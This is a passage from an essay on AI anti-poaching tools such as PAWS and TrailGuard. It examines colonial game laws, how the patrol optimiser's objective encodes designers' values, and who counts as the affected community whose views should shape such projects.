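# Whose values an AI project should serve when its designers and the affected community disagree: the case of conservation and poaching

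## Anti-poaching projects and the people they affect

Wildlife parks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help stop poaching, which is illegal hunting or trapping. Computer scientists build the systems, usually with a park authority or a conservation charity. They usually assume that less poaching would be good, but the people who live around the park may disagree. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case in which a community sees nothing wrong with hunting elephants, while the designers of an AI project have set out to prevent poaching. The case raises the questions of how the designers would find out about the disagreement and what they should do once they know.

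Bondi and colleagues, three computer scientists and a philosopher, discuss the scenario in only a few lines. They advise consulting the community early, before anyone has put much into the project, and accepting that the project may have to end if the consultation fails. They do not say who hunts these elephants or why, who made the hunting illegal, or who is paying for the software. In a real park, the answers to both questions would depend on these facts.

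Anti-poaching AI projects belong to a field that its members call "AI for social good". In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) surveyed more than a thousand of the field's papers and listed protecting wildlife from poaching among its successes. They acknowledged that social good has no widely accepted definition, but thought this might be more of a strength than a problem, because a loose boundary lets more researchers join in. A loose definition can help a research field grow, but it is less reassuring to villagers when the problem a project aims to solve is their own hunting.

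Patrol-planning software, such as PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), suggests where rangers should walk. Camera traps take a picture when something moves in front of them, and some, such as Intel's TrailGuard AI, now carry software that detects people. Drones watch ground that rangers cannot cover on foot. When these tools work as intended, they often lead a ranger to a person, and a camera set for poachers can photograph anyone who walks past. Mark Latonero, a critic whom Bondi and colleagues cite, used TrailGuard as an example of well-meaning companies lacking the local knowledge that the problem requires.

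### What poaching is

Poaching is a legal category. In *Toward a new understanding of the links between poverty and illegal wildlife hunting*, Duffy, St John and colleagues (2015) prefer the term "illegal hunting", which they define as any taking of wildlife that the state or the animals' private owner has not explicitly sanctioned. Under this definition, a man may legally shoot an antelope outside a park but would be poaching if he shot the same animal inside the boundary.

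Some people use "poaching" more narrowly. Laos's tiger action plan for 2010–2020 reserved the word for killing for commercial trade, according to *A conceptual framework for understanding illegal killing of large carnivores*, and most wildlife treaties avoid it, instead stating what is prohibited. The broad legal sense is more useful for thinking about AI projects, because rangers enforce the law as it stands. In this sense, calling someone a poacher means only that they broke a hunting law, whether or not the species is at risk or the poacher's neighbours object.

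Much poaching is for meat. Hunters go out with dogs or set snares, loops of wire that tighten around whatever walks into them. For *Illegal Hunting and Bushmeat Trade around Save Valley Conservancy*, Zisadza, Mrewa and colleagues (2025) interviewed 133 illegal hunters in south-eastern Zimbabwe, and 96% said they hunted to feed their households. Nearly all of them also sold some of the meat, at about two US dollars a kilogram, so subsistence and commercial hunting are hard to separate there. The researchers found their interviewees partly by referral and partly among captured hunters, so we can infer little from these figures about villagers at large. Duffy and colleagues describe the same overlap between subsistence and commercial hunting elsewhere, for instance when a logging company arrives in a remote forest and its workers need food.

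People also kill animals that cause them losses, such as elephants that trample crops and lions that take cattle. Of the Zimbabwean hunters, 62% gave retaliation for such losses as a motive. In some places the law allows a person to kill an animal that is threatening people or property, so whether a farmer counts as a poacher may depend on when they kill the animal.

The trade in ivory and rhino horn works on a different scale, typically through organised groups with firearms. A conservation manager told Ncube (2026), in *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection, says expert*, that poachers in South Africa killed 420 rhinos in 2024 and 352 in 2025. They killed another 230 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bega (2026), in *SA's rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025*. Of the elephant carcasses that monitors found, 58% in Central Africa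 and 30% in Eastern Africa showed illegal killing, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Conserving elephants*. The poachers are not always poor villagers. *Poaching Detection Technologies* lists former soldiers, pilots and wildlife vets among those who have joined the rhino trade, though the poacher usually receives only $1,000 to $9,000, a small part of the horn's value.

Zambia's Luangwa Valley illustrates the case for stopping illegal hunting. The valley had about 4,000 black rhinos in 1973 and none by 1995, and its elephant population fell by 75% between 1970 and 2012. *Persistent Illegal Hunting of Wildlife in an African Landscape* attributes both losses to illegal hunting. It adds that snaring has raised death rates among the valley's other animals, so ivory gangs are not the only hunters doing harm. The elephant hunters in the scenario could want meat, revenge, ivory or some combination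 of these, since an elephant that flattened a field also has tusks.

### Where the game laws came from

Many African hunting laws date from colonial rule, and Africans had little or no say in them. In May 1900 seven powers, all with European rulers, signed the *Convention For The Preservation Of Wild Animals, Birds, And Fish In Africa* in London. They agreed to create game reserves, limit the use of nets and pitfalls, and ban hunting without a government licence. They also sorted animals by their value to humans, agreeing to protect giraffes and gorillas but to reduce the numbers of lions, leopards and crocodiles, which they listed as "harmful".

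In 1902, a hunting licence that covered elephants cost £25 in North Eastern Rhodesia, according to the Rhodesian Study Circle's *North Eastern Rhodesia*. That was a tenth of the yearly salary Britain paid its game ranger in East Africa. The government reported the salary to Parliament the following year and gave an assurance that "natives" in East Africa could not own precision weapons (Hansard, 1903). *The empire of nature* (MacKenzie, 1997) traces how such laws, and then the reserves and parks, cut Africans off from game that Europeans could still hunt.

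The Waata of eastern Kenya hunted elephants with longbows and poisoned arrows, ate the meat, and bartered ivory to traders on the coast. Killing an elephant was a rite of passage, and tusks or meat went to a bride's family. Britain banned unauthorised "native" hunting in 1897 (Mongabay, *Like you, I fear the demise of the elephants*, 2024). *The Impact of Colonial Policies on the Waata People of Kilifi County* (Wambua, Wekesa and Mwangi, 2021) uses colonial archives and 122 interviews to describe the restrictions that followed. Regulations of 1900 outlawed possessing ivory and killing female elephants. From 1906 only licence holders could hunt, and district officers decided who got a licence. In 1948 the government made the Waata's hunting ground part of Tsavo National Park and moved them out. In 1951 it banned owning any part of a game animal.

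Colonial records describe the evictions as peaceful, but Waata elders who spoke to Wambua and colleagues in 2020 remembered officials forcing people onto trucks and burning their huts. They called the warden, David Sheldrick, *saa nane*, Swahili for two o'clock, because he held his meetings at that hour. At the meetings he told them that the land belonged to the government. From 1956 Sheldrick ran a campaign against the remaining hunters, with informers and with methods that the colony had used against the Mau Mau uprising. The most famous hunter, Galogalo Kafonde, gave himself up in June 1959. In the statement that Mongabay reproduces, he said, "Like you, I fear the demise of the elephants," and blamed rich people who wanted more and more.

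The Waata traded ivory, although one elder told IFAW, an animal welfare charity, that they took only what they ate. Wambua and colleagues link the persistence of poaching in Tsavo to the rise in ivory prices after the Second World War. But the Waata seem unlikely to have been the main cause of the elephants' decline. Hunters supplying Europe and the United States killed an estimated 40,000 elephants a year between 1850 and 1914. Steinhart's *Hunters, Poachers and Gamekeepers* (1989) quotes a letter from February 1948, the year Tsavo became a national park, in which the colony's own game warden admitted that game had gone from practically the whole of the European settled area, where most people were not prepared to have it on their farms.

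The campaign removed the hunters, and the elephants around Tsavo multiplied to more than 40,000, stripped the vegetation, and went hungry in the drought of 1960–61. Wambua and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the hunters, though the drought must have contributed a good deal. A scheme to employ Waata men to cull elephants brought the Waata little benefit once others took an interest in the ivory.

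After independence, new governments kept the colonial game laws and often extended them, and Kenya banned hunting altogether in 1977. Duffy and colleagues write that some communities in sub-Saharan Africa still resist wildlife law because they claim a right to the animals. Philosophers disagree about whether an unjust law binds the people it excluded.

### Who wants what

The designers of an anti-poaching system are the people who build it and the funders and organisations that help set its goals. Their interests can differ. Researchers need publications, and Bondi and colleagues complain that a field deployment may take months or years yet earn little more credit from reviewers than a week-long experiment. This gives researchers a reason to want a new method even when the park needs an old one that keeps working. A company may fund the work to show its social responsibility, one of the motives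 that Shi and colleagues list, and a successful launch can do that even if nobody maintains the cameras afterwards.

The operator is the body that uses the system in the field, such as a park authority or a charity like African Parks, which manages 24 protected areas in 13 countries. Operators put their own parks first, which can bring them into conflict with one another. Between 2024 and 2025, rhino killings fell from 198 to 63 at South Africa's Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park but rose from 88 to 175 in Kruger National Park. Donovan Jooste of African Parks told Ncube that criminal networks are mobile and quick to exploit weakness. An operator would see a system as successful even if it merely drove poachers into a neighbouring park, where poaching would then get worse.

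Zisadza and colleagues report that the rangers who have to walk the patrols mostly work with low pay, too few staff and too little equipment, so a ranger might prefer basic equipment such as boots to a better-planned patrol route.

The people who live near the park and the people who hunt in it are overlapping groups, but not identical ones. A herder may want the grass inside the boundary and have no strong view about elephants. A hunter may want something that money does not replace. Duffy and colleagues retell a case from northern Pakistan, where the International Union for Conservation of Nature helped set up a scheme to save the Himalayan ibex, a wild goat. Local people were to stop hunting it, foreign hunters would buy permits, and the villages would share the proceeds with the national government. Local hunting continued, largely because it brought men prestige, and the people who had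 controlled the meat did not control the new money. Herders and hunters both belong to the affected community, which includes everyone whose life, land, livelihood or data the project changes, whether or not they use the system.

The state makes the hunting law and often has tourism income to protect. Mongabay cites an estimate that wildlife and nature tourism generates $48 billion a year in Africa, and observes that governments tend to put this value ahead of the grazing, firewood and game on which the parks' neighbours rely. A distant public also pays for conservation through donations and holidays, and most of its members never meet those neighbours. This public can disagree with African governments too. Some southern African governments have long wanted to sell their ivory stocks, while the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, has fought the ivory trade for more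 than forty years. EIA's *Consensus on ivory trade at the forthcoming CITES CoP20 summit unlikely* described states as still divided over the trade before their late 2025 meeting under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species.

### Values, priorities, interests and preferences

A villager who says there is nothing wrong with hunting elephants could have several different kinds of reasons, and it helps to have a separate word for each.

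The designers value the survival of elephants. According to research that IFAW summarises, the Waata believed that the sky-god Waaqa had given them the wild animals, the bow and the skill of making poison. On that view, a warden who stopped a hunter was keeping him from using what Waaqa had given him.

A priority is the rank a person gives one goal among others. Kafonde and Sheldrick both wanted elephants to survive, if Kafonde meant what he said, but they could still have ranked that goal very differently relative to feeding a Waata family. Bondi and colleagues give a milder example in which designers and community agree that public health matters but disagree about which measures should come first.

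Something is in a person's interest if it makes their life go better, whether or not they ask for it or know of it. One Waata woman told Wambua and colleagues that in the dry seasons of her childhood, elephants dug holes in the riverbed to reach water, and people then fetched their cooking water from the holes. She had an interest in elephants living nearby, whatever she thought about hunting them.

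Bondi and colleagues, following the economist Amartya Sen, point out that a person's preferences depend on the options available to them, so the same person might prefer something else in better circumstances. In Zimbabwe, 78% of the hunters named unemployment as a reason for hunting, and some of them would presumably stop setting snares if they had a steady wage. The ibex hunters in Pakistan were offered money and kept hunting. If a designer asked both groups whether they wanted to continue, both might say yes.

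## How an anti-poaching system expresses its designers' values

PAWS predicts what hunters will do from rangers' patrol records, without anyone having to ask the hunters. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at Harvard, started the project after hearing figures on extinction at a World Bank event in the early 2010s, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020). His group had already written software to schedule police patrols at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on American flights and Coast Guard boats in harbours. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), success in that work led the group to conservation, which also had too few guards for the ground they had to cover. The group adapted its airport model, in which a defender protects terminals against a terrorist who has studied the patrols, by making the park the defender and whoever sets the snare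 the attacker.

### From patrol records to patrol routes

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the system in detail, using records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth national parks in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Rangers there carry GPS units and log what they see in SMART (Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool), which a group of conservation organisations developed for patrol records. They enter live animals, people, campsites, cut trees, cartridges, snares and carcasses. The researchers sort these entries into poaching and everything else.

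They then divide the park into 1 km squares, of which Murchison Falls has 4,613. Each square gets about twenty features, such as its slope, forest cover, animal density and distance from the nearest river or road. Local villages are also included as a distance from the square.

The researchers divide time into three-month periods. For each period, they label a square 1 if rangers found any sign of poaching there and 0 if they found none. In Murchison Falls 14.3% of the labels were 1s, and in Srepok only 0.36%. The 1s are reliable because a snare proves that somebody set it, but a 0 may only mean that the rangers missed a wire in long grass. To allow for this, the researchers train a series of models that each ignore the 0s from squares where rangers walked less than a certain distance, and then combine the predictions.

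This produces a curve for every square. For square v, the curve g_v(c_v) gives the predicted chance that rangers will find signs of poaching when the patrol effort is c_v, which is roughly how far they walk there. The curve usually rises with effort, but in some squares it stays close to zero however far the rangers walk, because almost nobody hunts there.

An optimiser then picks the routes. Each patrol must start and end at a ranger post, and the park can afford only so many patrols (K) of a given length (T). Within those limits the program looks for the plan that will

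maximise Σ_v g_v(c_v), subject to Σ_v c_v = T × K.

The system adds up the chance of finding snares in each square. It then makes this total, called the objective function, as large as the available effort allows.

Xu and colleagues also offer a cautious version, which replaces g_v with g_v − β·g_v·ν_v. Here ν_v measures how uncertain the prediction is, and β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how heavily to penalise that uncertainty. They report that planning this way improves detection by 30% on average. But they scored the plans with the cautious formula itself, and a plan built to maximise a formula always scores at least as well on it as a plan built for something else, so the 30% doesn't measure how many more snares rangers found. A high β also steers patrols towards areas rangers already know, so it probably most affects people who already see a lot of rangers.

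### What the objective counts

The training data records a snare set for an antelope and a butchered elephant in the same way, as a 1 for poaching. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that people in the two Ugandan parks hunt both for trade, as with elephants, and for meat to eat themselves. But most of the signs that rangers find are snares, so a model trained on them mainly learns where people set snares. Although *Stay Ahead of Poachers* opens with elephants, rhinos and tigers, the patrols it plans will spend most of their time looking for snares.

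All of this hunting is illegal, and snares kill rare animals too. Srepok's rangers find them set for leopards. That is a good reason to count snares, but it hardly shows that a snare and a dead elephant should count the same. The software doesn't require a single label either. SMART, the partnership behind the patrol software, says in its account of a PAWS trial in Belize that managers can narrow the predictions to one kind of illegal activity, such as logging. Rangers could separate elephant carcasses from snares in the same way. They could not separate a snare set to feed the hunter's household from one set to supply the market, because the wire is the same and, as in Zimbabwe, one hunter often does both.

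The model also treats every hunter as an adversary. Rangers score 1 for each "attack" (the technical term for setting a snare) they detect. The model uses the hunter's payoff only to predict where the hunter will go. Perrault and colleagues say that their projects begin by studying a problem "from the perspective of the decision-making agent" and by asking who the agents are. A contest between a defender and an attacker needs only two agents, so the model leaves out everyone else, such as a woman who gathers firewood in the park.

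Listening to people in the field changed PAWS. Lily Xu and Tambe rode with Srepok's patrols and learned that rangers follow clues such as trampled grass, so it made no sense to prescribe an exact path. They also learned that patrols camp out for several nights, so they began including campsites with running water in the recommendations. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* describes consulting only rangers, park managers and conservation staff, and a similar trip to a village might have changed the label.

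Xu and colleagues measure success by the number of snares removed, counting each as one animal's life potentially saved. But the 2020 deterrence study cites an estimate that rangers remove only about 10% of snares, so most of the good that patrols do must come from deterring hunters, which is a different goal from finding snares. If the villages around a park agreed to stop hunting and kept their word, rangers would find nothing and this measure would fall to zero.

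The same research group chose a different objective in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021). There, the optimiser maximises the total wildlife left in the park at the end of the planning period, which the researchers say is what rangers care about most. In that model, a patrol that finds nothing can still be worthwhile because it makes snaring less likely the following month. The designers therefore had a choice of objective. Neither objective has a term for the people nearby, and the newer one still combines all wildlife into a single density for each square.

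Both studies of deterrence found that patrols move hunting from one place to another. In the Queen Elizabeth records, more patrolling in a square made poaching less likely there in the next period and more likely in the surrounding squares. Lily Xu told Mongabay that planners could use this to keep hunters out of "the areas we think are more important to protect" and accept some compromise in neighboring areas. It matters who decides which areas are more important, because the neighboring areas may be close to a village.

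A term for the welfare of nearby households would have to include the harm from lost meat, fines and arrests, and the benefit of any safety or tourist income that patrols bring. For most households the lost meat probably matters more than arrests and fines, because those are rare, though each may be a disaster for the family involved. Patrols in Queen Elizabeth recorded 89,491 observations between 2010 and 2016. Of these, 2,063 were of poaching and 111 were of poachers in person, and 54 of those encounters ended in an arrest or fine, which is about eight a year in a park of 2,500 square kilometres.

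The designers could also say that the omission is right. Police don't weigh the distress of a burglar's family when they plan patrols, and we don't expect them to, because we leave that to lawmakers and judges. This argument seems sound where the people under a law had some part in making it, but weaker in a place like Tsavo, where the Waata had no part in making the law.

The researchers have noticed the gap. In *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023), which Tambe also signed, Xu, Rolf and colleagues warn that AI can "reinforce existing power structures" and want planners to optimise for social and economic goals as well as environmental ones. They give no formula, but even a simple one shows how much the result would depend on the numbers in it.

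### Two routes through an invented park

Suppose a park can send out only one patrol this week and must choose between two routes. The edge route runs near the villages, where people set snares for meat. The interior route crosses ground where elephants gather and armed hunters follow them. Snares catch animals while the hunter is away, so rangers on the edge route would find snares but seldom the people who set them. Ivory hunters have to be there to shoot, so a patrol on the interior route would be more likely to lead to arrests, and some of those hunters come from the same villages.

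| | Edge route | Interior route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finds of meat snaring | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected finds of elephant poaching | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected arrests | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score if every find counts 1 | **3.1** | 1.5 |
| Score if an elephant find counts 10 | 4.0 | **6.0** |
| The same, less 6 for each arrest | **3.4** | 3.0 |

The same predictions can send a patrol to different places, depending on how the park values the outcomes. If the park counts every find equally, as in PAWS, the patrol goes to the edge. If it counts an elephant find as ten snare finds, the patrol goes to the interior. If it then subtracts 6 for the harm that each arrest does to a household, the patrol goes back to the edge.

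Let w be the weight on an elephant find and a the weight on avoiding an arrest. The edge route scores 3 + 0.1w − 0.1a and the interior route scores 1 + 0.5w − 0.5a, so the interior wins only when w − a is greater than 5. A conservation charity and a village council could therefore accept every prediction in the table and still choose different routes. PAWS in effect sets w to 1 and, by leaving arrests out of its formula, sets a to 0, whether or not anyone intended that.

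Some villagers might set a below zero for strangers, because they would be glad to see an armed gang arrested. Others might want no patrol at all. No choice of w and a can represent them, because the constraint is an equation that requires the plan to use all the available effort. Whether to send rangers, and how many, is decided before the optimiser runs, and it only determines where they go.

### What the field tests found

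For the tests in Murchison Falls, the researchers picked blocks of 2 km by 2 km that rangers had seldom patrolled, so that the model could not succeed just by reproducing past patrol patterns. They sorted the blocks into high, medium and low risk and did not tell the rangers the ratings. From January to March 2018, the rangers found signs of poaching in 17 of the 36 high-risk blocks they visited, 7 of 34 medium-risk blocks and 1 of 13 low-risk blocks. In a shorter round at the end of 2017, they had found signs in 6 of 18 high-risk blocks, 5 of 21 medium-risk blocks and 2 of 10 low-risk blocks.

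The order is as predicted, but the rangers walked further in the higher-risk groups, and people who walk further find more. In the 2018 round they covered 197.4 km in high-risk squares, 83.4 km in medium and 45.1 km in low. Per 100 km, they found signs in 8.6 high-risk squares, 8.4 medium and 2.2 low. This correction is rough, since a second snare in the same square adds nothing to the count, but it suggests that the model was better at identifying low-risk squares than at separating high-risk from medium-risk ones. Xu and colleagues take the uneven walking as a good sign, because it suggests that the rangers' own sense of where to go agreed with the model, but it also suggests that the rangers already knew some of what the model predicted.

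The field test in Srepok gives better evidence. The researchers chose five blocks of 3 km by 3 km for each risk group and gave the rangers only the coordinates. Between December 2018 and January 2019, the rangers found signs of poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares, 5 of 40 medium-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk squares. They walked or rode similar distances in the high-risk and medium-risk groups and only a little less in the low-risk group. In a second round, in February and March, they found signs in 7 of 22 high-risk squares and again none in the low-risk ones. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

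The number of snares removed at Srepok is weaker evidence of the model's effect than it sounds. Rangers removed more than 1,000 in the first month, compared with the two or three hundred they told researchers they usually removed. But they were working in places they had rarely visited, where old snares may have piled up, and two thirds of the blocks they were sent to were medium or low risk. The sanctuary also had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016. In discussing an earlier test in Queen Elizabeth, Xu and colleagues warn against comparing a trial with past averages, because things other than the model may have changed.

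So the model can rank squares by the chance of finding poaching, at least in these parks and seasons. That is useful to a ranger with a motorbike and 4,300 square kilometres to cover. The tests did not measure whether the sanctuary had more leopards a year later, or whether the people who had set the thousand snares lost meals or income, or just bought wire for new ones.

### From trials to a feature of SMART

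In 2019 Xu and colleagues hoped to bring PAWS to 800 protected areas, the number using SMART, by building it into SMART. By November 2020, according to Mongabay, a SMART update included the risk maps, but the route planner was not ready. Parks can keep patrol records in SMART without using the risk maps. SMART's later account of a trial in the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize still describes PAWS as a beta version for testing. People in the reserve hunt with guns and bait rather than snares, and the researchers expected poaching there to be harder to predict.

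Kong, Wang and colleagues, including Xu and Tambe, built a successor called WildFlow, described in *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025). It estimates where poaching happens separately from where rangers find it, and it allows for hunters moving to neighbouring squares. On a standard measure of accuracy, it beat the best older method by 7.0% in Murchison Falls and 10.2% in Queen Elizabeth, though a simple linear model often came close. The team planned trials in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park, and would then integrate WildFlow with SMART if the results were good.

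The system's values have changed less than its mathematics. The label is still 0 or 1, and the planned trials would measure snares found per kilometre and whether higher-risk areas yielded more of them. Kong and colleagues promise to hold workshops for rangers' feedback and to keep finding and reducing bias in the model. Checking for bias would catch a model that overrates the risk near one village, but it would not involve asking the villagers whether snaring for meat should count as much as poaching for ivory.

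SMART is also merging with EarthRanger, a system that shows rangers, animals and alerts on a live map, to form a single platform called SERCA. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to this in 2025 and that development began in 2026. In the Wildlife Conservation Society's announcement, *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation*, SMART's director names communities among those who will use the new tools. If the platform comes with a default label for poaching, many parks may adopt that label without discussing it.

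Laure Joanny, who studies law-enforcement technology in conservation at the University of Sheffield, told Mongabay in 2020 that she worried money and attention would go to PAWS instead of to the reasons people poach, which can include protest against local rules. Tambe answered that feedback had been mostly positive and that rangers in Cambodia reported finding 5 to 20 times more snares. If Joanny is right about the causes, finding more snares does not resolve her concern, because people with the same reasons to poach can set new ones.

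### A camera and a village patrol

The TrailGuard camera involves a similar choice. RESOLVE's *TrailGuard AI and Nightjar*, a product page from the charity that developed the camera with Intel and other companies, says that the camera recognises certain animals, humans and vehicles and immediately sends rangers a picture. It is small enough to hide beside a trail. Software can learn to recognise people but not to tell which of them are poachers, so the park has to decide what a person on that trail is probably doing. Where neighbours are allowed to enter the park to collect firewood or visit graves, many of the alerts will be about them.

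Latonero saw a lack of local knowledge, but the digital anthropologist Payal Arora (2021), in *AI isn't going to save us*, used the same camera to argue that technology companies are repeating a history of "self-defined goodness". A company could meet Latonero's objection by hiring people who know the trails, which might help it hide the camera better and catch more hunters. Arora's objection would remain, because the company would still have decided for itself what counted as good. RESOLVE's answer, as far as its page gives one, is that parks are short of staff and that the camera watches for threats to local communities as well as to wildlife. That may well be true where armed gangs pass through, but the communities would be the ones to ask.

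Another way to bring local people in is to give them a job. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching*, worked with the conservation group WWF on a tiger habitat in north-east China where villagers already patrol alongside rangers. Each villager covers one area of 2 km by 2 km at least twice a week for the whole season, while rangers move about. The model divides both kinds of patroller among 21 such areas. The protection of area i is

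c_i = min(e^p·p_i + e^v·v_i, 1),

where p_i is the ranger effort there, v_i is the number of villagers, and e^p and e^v say how effective a ranger and a villager are. A poacher looks at the result and goes wherever the expected gain is highest. The program arranges the patrols so that this choice turns out as well as possible for the conservation agency.

Nobody knew the true effectiveness of rangers (e^p) or villagers (e^v), so Wu and colleagues tried 45 combinations of values. They calculated that the new plans improved the agency's expected score by between 25.9% and 152.6%, but no one had yet walked the routes. The model can also be used to plan hiring, given that a ranger costs three times as much as a villager. If a ranger's effectiveness is 0.8 and a villager's 0.2, the agency should spend new money on rangers first. At 0.6 and 0.4, it should spend all of it on villagers.

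Villagers are often willing to patrol only a fixed area, because that makes the rest of their work easier to plan, and Wu and colleagues include this preference as a constraint. In every other respect, the model treats a villager as a cheaper and less flexible ranger. The paper assumes that rangers and villagers are "fully cooperative", meaning that they share the agency's goal and that a villager who finds a neighbour's snare will remove it. Some would, and might be glad of the pay. But the model can represent a villager who thinks the neighbour had every right to set the snare only as someone who patrols badly, with a lower value of e^v.

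## Who belongs to the affected community and who speaks for it

A villager who patrols for the park and the neighbour whose snare he removes both belong to the affected community. So do their families, and perhaps the people who would have bought the meat. Designers who want to consult the community must first decide who belongs to it.

A person belongs to the affected community if the project changes their life, land, livelihood or data, compared with what would have happened anyway. If rangers already walk past a village every week and the software keeps that route, the patrol doesn't count as an effect of the project, but a hidden camera that the project adds to the same path does.

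### Testing the definition

A village inside the park clearly belongs to the affected community. Rangers pass through it, cameras photograph its people, and better patrols may change what they eat and how safe they are. The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that living nearby matters only because it usually makes people's dealings with each other more frequent, more varied, deeper and more certain. To decide who else belongs, a project can check those four things directly instead of drawing a circle on the map.

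People in a village 40 km from the park may buy poached meat without ever seeing a ranger. If most of the village's meat comes from the park, successful patrols would raise the price or end the supply. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives a parallel from Stockholm, where only city residents could vote in a local referendum on congestion charges, although many people commuted in from the suburbs. The village may have no right to illegal meat, which is a reason to give its loss less weight, but it would still be affected.

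Herders who pass through once a year rarely deal with the park, but it certainly affects them, possibly deeply. In a drought, ten days of grazing inside the boundary could decide whether a herd survives. The herders will also miss any meeting the project holds while they are away.

Locally recruited rangers belong to the affected community in two ways, because they use the system and live beside the people it helps them catch. But their wages depend on the park, so consulting them is not a substitute for consulting their neighbours.

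The definition works least well for families evicted a generation ago. If they now live far away, new patrol software may change nothing in their daily lives, because they already lost what they had in the park when they were evicted. Excluding them for that reason would be perverse. The project may still affect their prospects, since closer monitoring probably makes the park less likely to let them back to graze animals or visit graves. They may also have a claim to the land regardless of what the project does.

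Practitioners of value sensitive design, a method for building systems around human values, distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it. Rangers and park managers are direct stakeholders, and almost everyone else in the affected community is an indirect one, including a hunter photographed by a camera. Indirect stakeholders don't necessarily have less to lose. A hunter can't opt out of the patrols that rangers plan with the risk maps, whereas a manager who dislikes the maps can ignore them.

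A stakeholder has only an interest, while a rights holder has a legal or moral claim over the land, the resource or the data. A tour company may have a large interest in elephants but no claim to the land they live on, while a family evicted from that land may have a strong claim to it even if the project barely affects them. A project can weigh the company's interest against other people's, but a rights holder's claim is a reason to seek permission.

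### The all-affected principle

Whom a project affects and who should have a say in it are separate questions. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that all must approve what touches all alike. They credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find.

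Dahl meant the principle for governments, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume also apply it to companies, charities and other bodies, so it could cover a conservation project. Influence can mean a vote, but it can also mean a chance to speak at a meeting, or a rule that requires the people in charge to review how their decision affects others.

The principle needs some limit. The Australian National University's *Thesis Proposal Review* gives the example of Sherlock, who bets £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Her answer will affect him, but he has no right to a say in it. An ivory dealer who has promised tusks to a buyer has much the same stake in where patrols go. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, ties the right to a say to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. This test would probably give a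 say to a household that depends on game for food, but not to a dealer whose stake is profit.

Goodin raised a deeper problem in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. As Lagerspetz explains it in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), who is affected often depends on the decision itself. In the invented park with two patrol routes, the edge route would affect people who set snares for meat, and the interior route would affect elephant hunters and their families. If only those whom the decision actually affects may take part in it, nobody can know who may take part until it has been made. It also seems wrong to say that the villages had no stake in the choice merely because the patrol went elsewhere.

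Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. The money for the patrol software could have paid for a clinic, or for cameras in another country, so the people those would have affected have a possible interest too. Goodin accepts that, in principle, virtually everyone should therefore have a vote on virtually everything. He concedes that this may be wildly impractical and wants institutions that come as close to it as possible.

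Lagerspetz doubts that "close" means anything here. If all of humanity cannot decide a question, a nation is not necessarily the next best group, ahead of a district or a village, because whatever made humanity unsuitable may also make the nation unsuitable. So a wildlife ministry cannot use the principle to show that it should decide simply because it answers to more people than a village council does.

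Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about whether including too many people does harm. Goodin thinks it doesn't, because people with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people whom a decision affects and a million whom it doesn't, all with equal votes. In practice the million would vote on prejudice, or on their opinions about how other people should live, and the thousand would lose control of their own affairs. Lagerspetz seems right about hunting, because people who live far from elephants often have firm views on it. What distant publics may ask for is a separate question, but counting them as part of the affected community would let them outvote everyone else in it.

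### When the scope is still open

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower test, under which a state should include everyone who would feel the foreseeable consequences of decisions it has the legal authority and the capacity to take. The test adapts well to a project. A team that builds patrol software can choose what to label as poaching, which data to use and perhaps the patrol routes, but it can't repeal the hunting law. A person would then belong to the affected community if any choice still open to the project could foreseeably and significantly affect their life, land, livelihood or data.

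Suppose a charity has a grant to use AI against poaching around one park. It could buy cameras, plan patrols, or predict which fields elephants will raid. The predictions would help farmers guard their fields, so they would have less reason to kill the elephants. The farmers have a stake in this choice even if the charity picks cameras, because they would then miss out on that help. Once the charity decides to put cameras on two trails, the remaining decisions mostly concern the people who use those trails.

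The list of people to consult should be longest at the start, when the designers probably know the fewest of them. Bondi and colleagues suggest that designers and their first partners draw up the list together, try to include at least one member of every affected group, and add any groups they later find missing. This approach is sensible, but a group that joins late has missed the decision about what to build. The approach also gives the first partners a good deal of influence over who else is consulted.

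A project also has to decide how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend on how much the decision affects them. Goodin defends equal votes in government because governments deal with many matters, so a person with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. He admits that this argument may not work for a single-purpose body such as a water board, and an anti-poaching project also has a single purpose. But he warns that people who are asked how much they have at stake have a reason to exaggerate. A project can probably make only rough distinctions, such as giving more time to people who could lose food or grazing than to people who could lose a view.

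### Differences within a village

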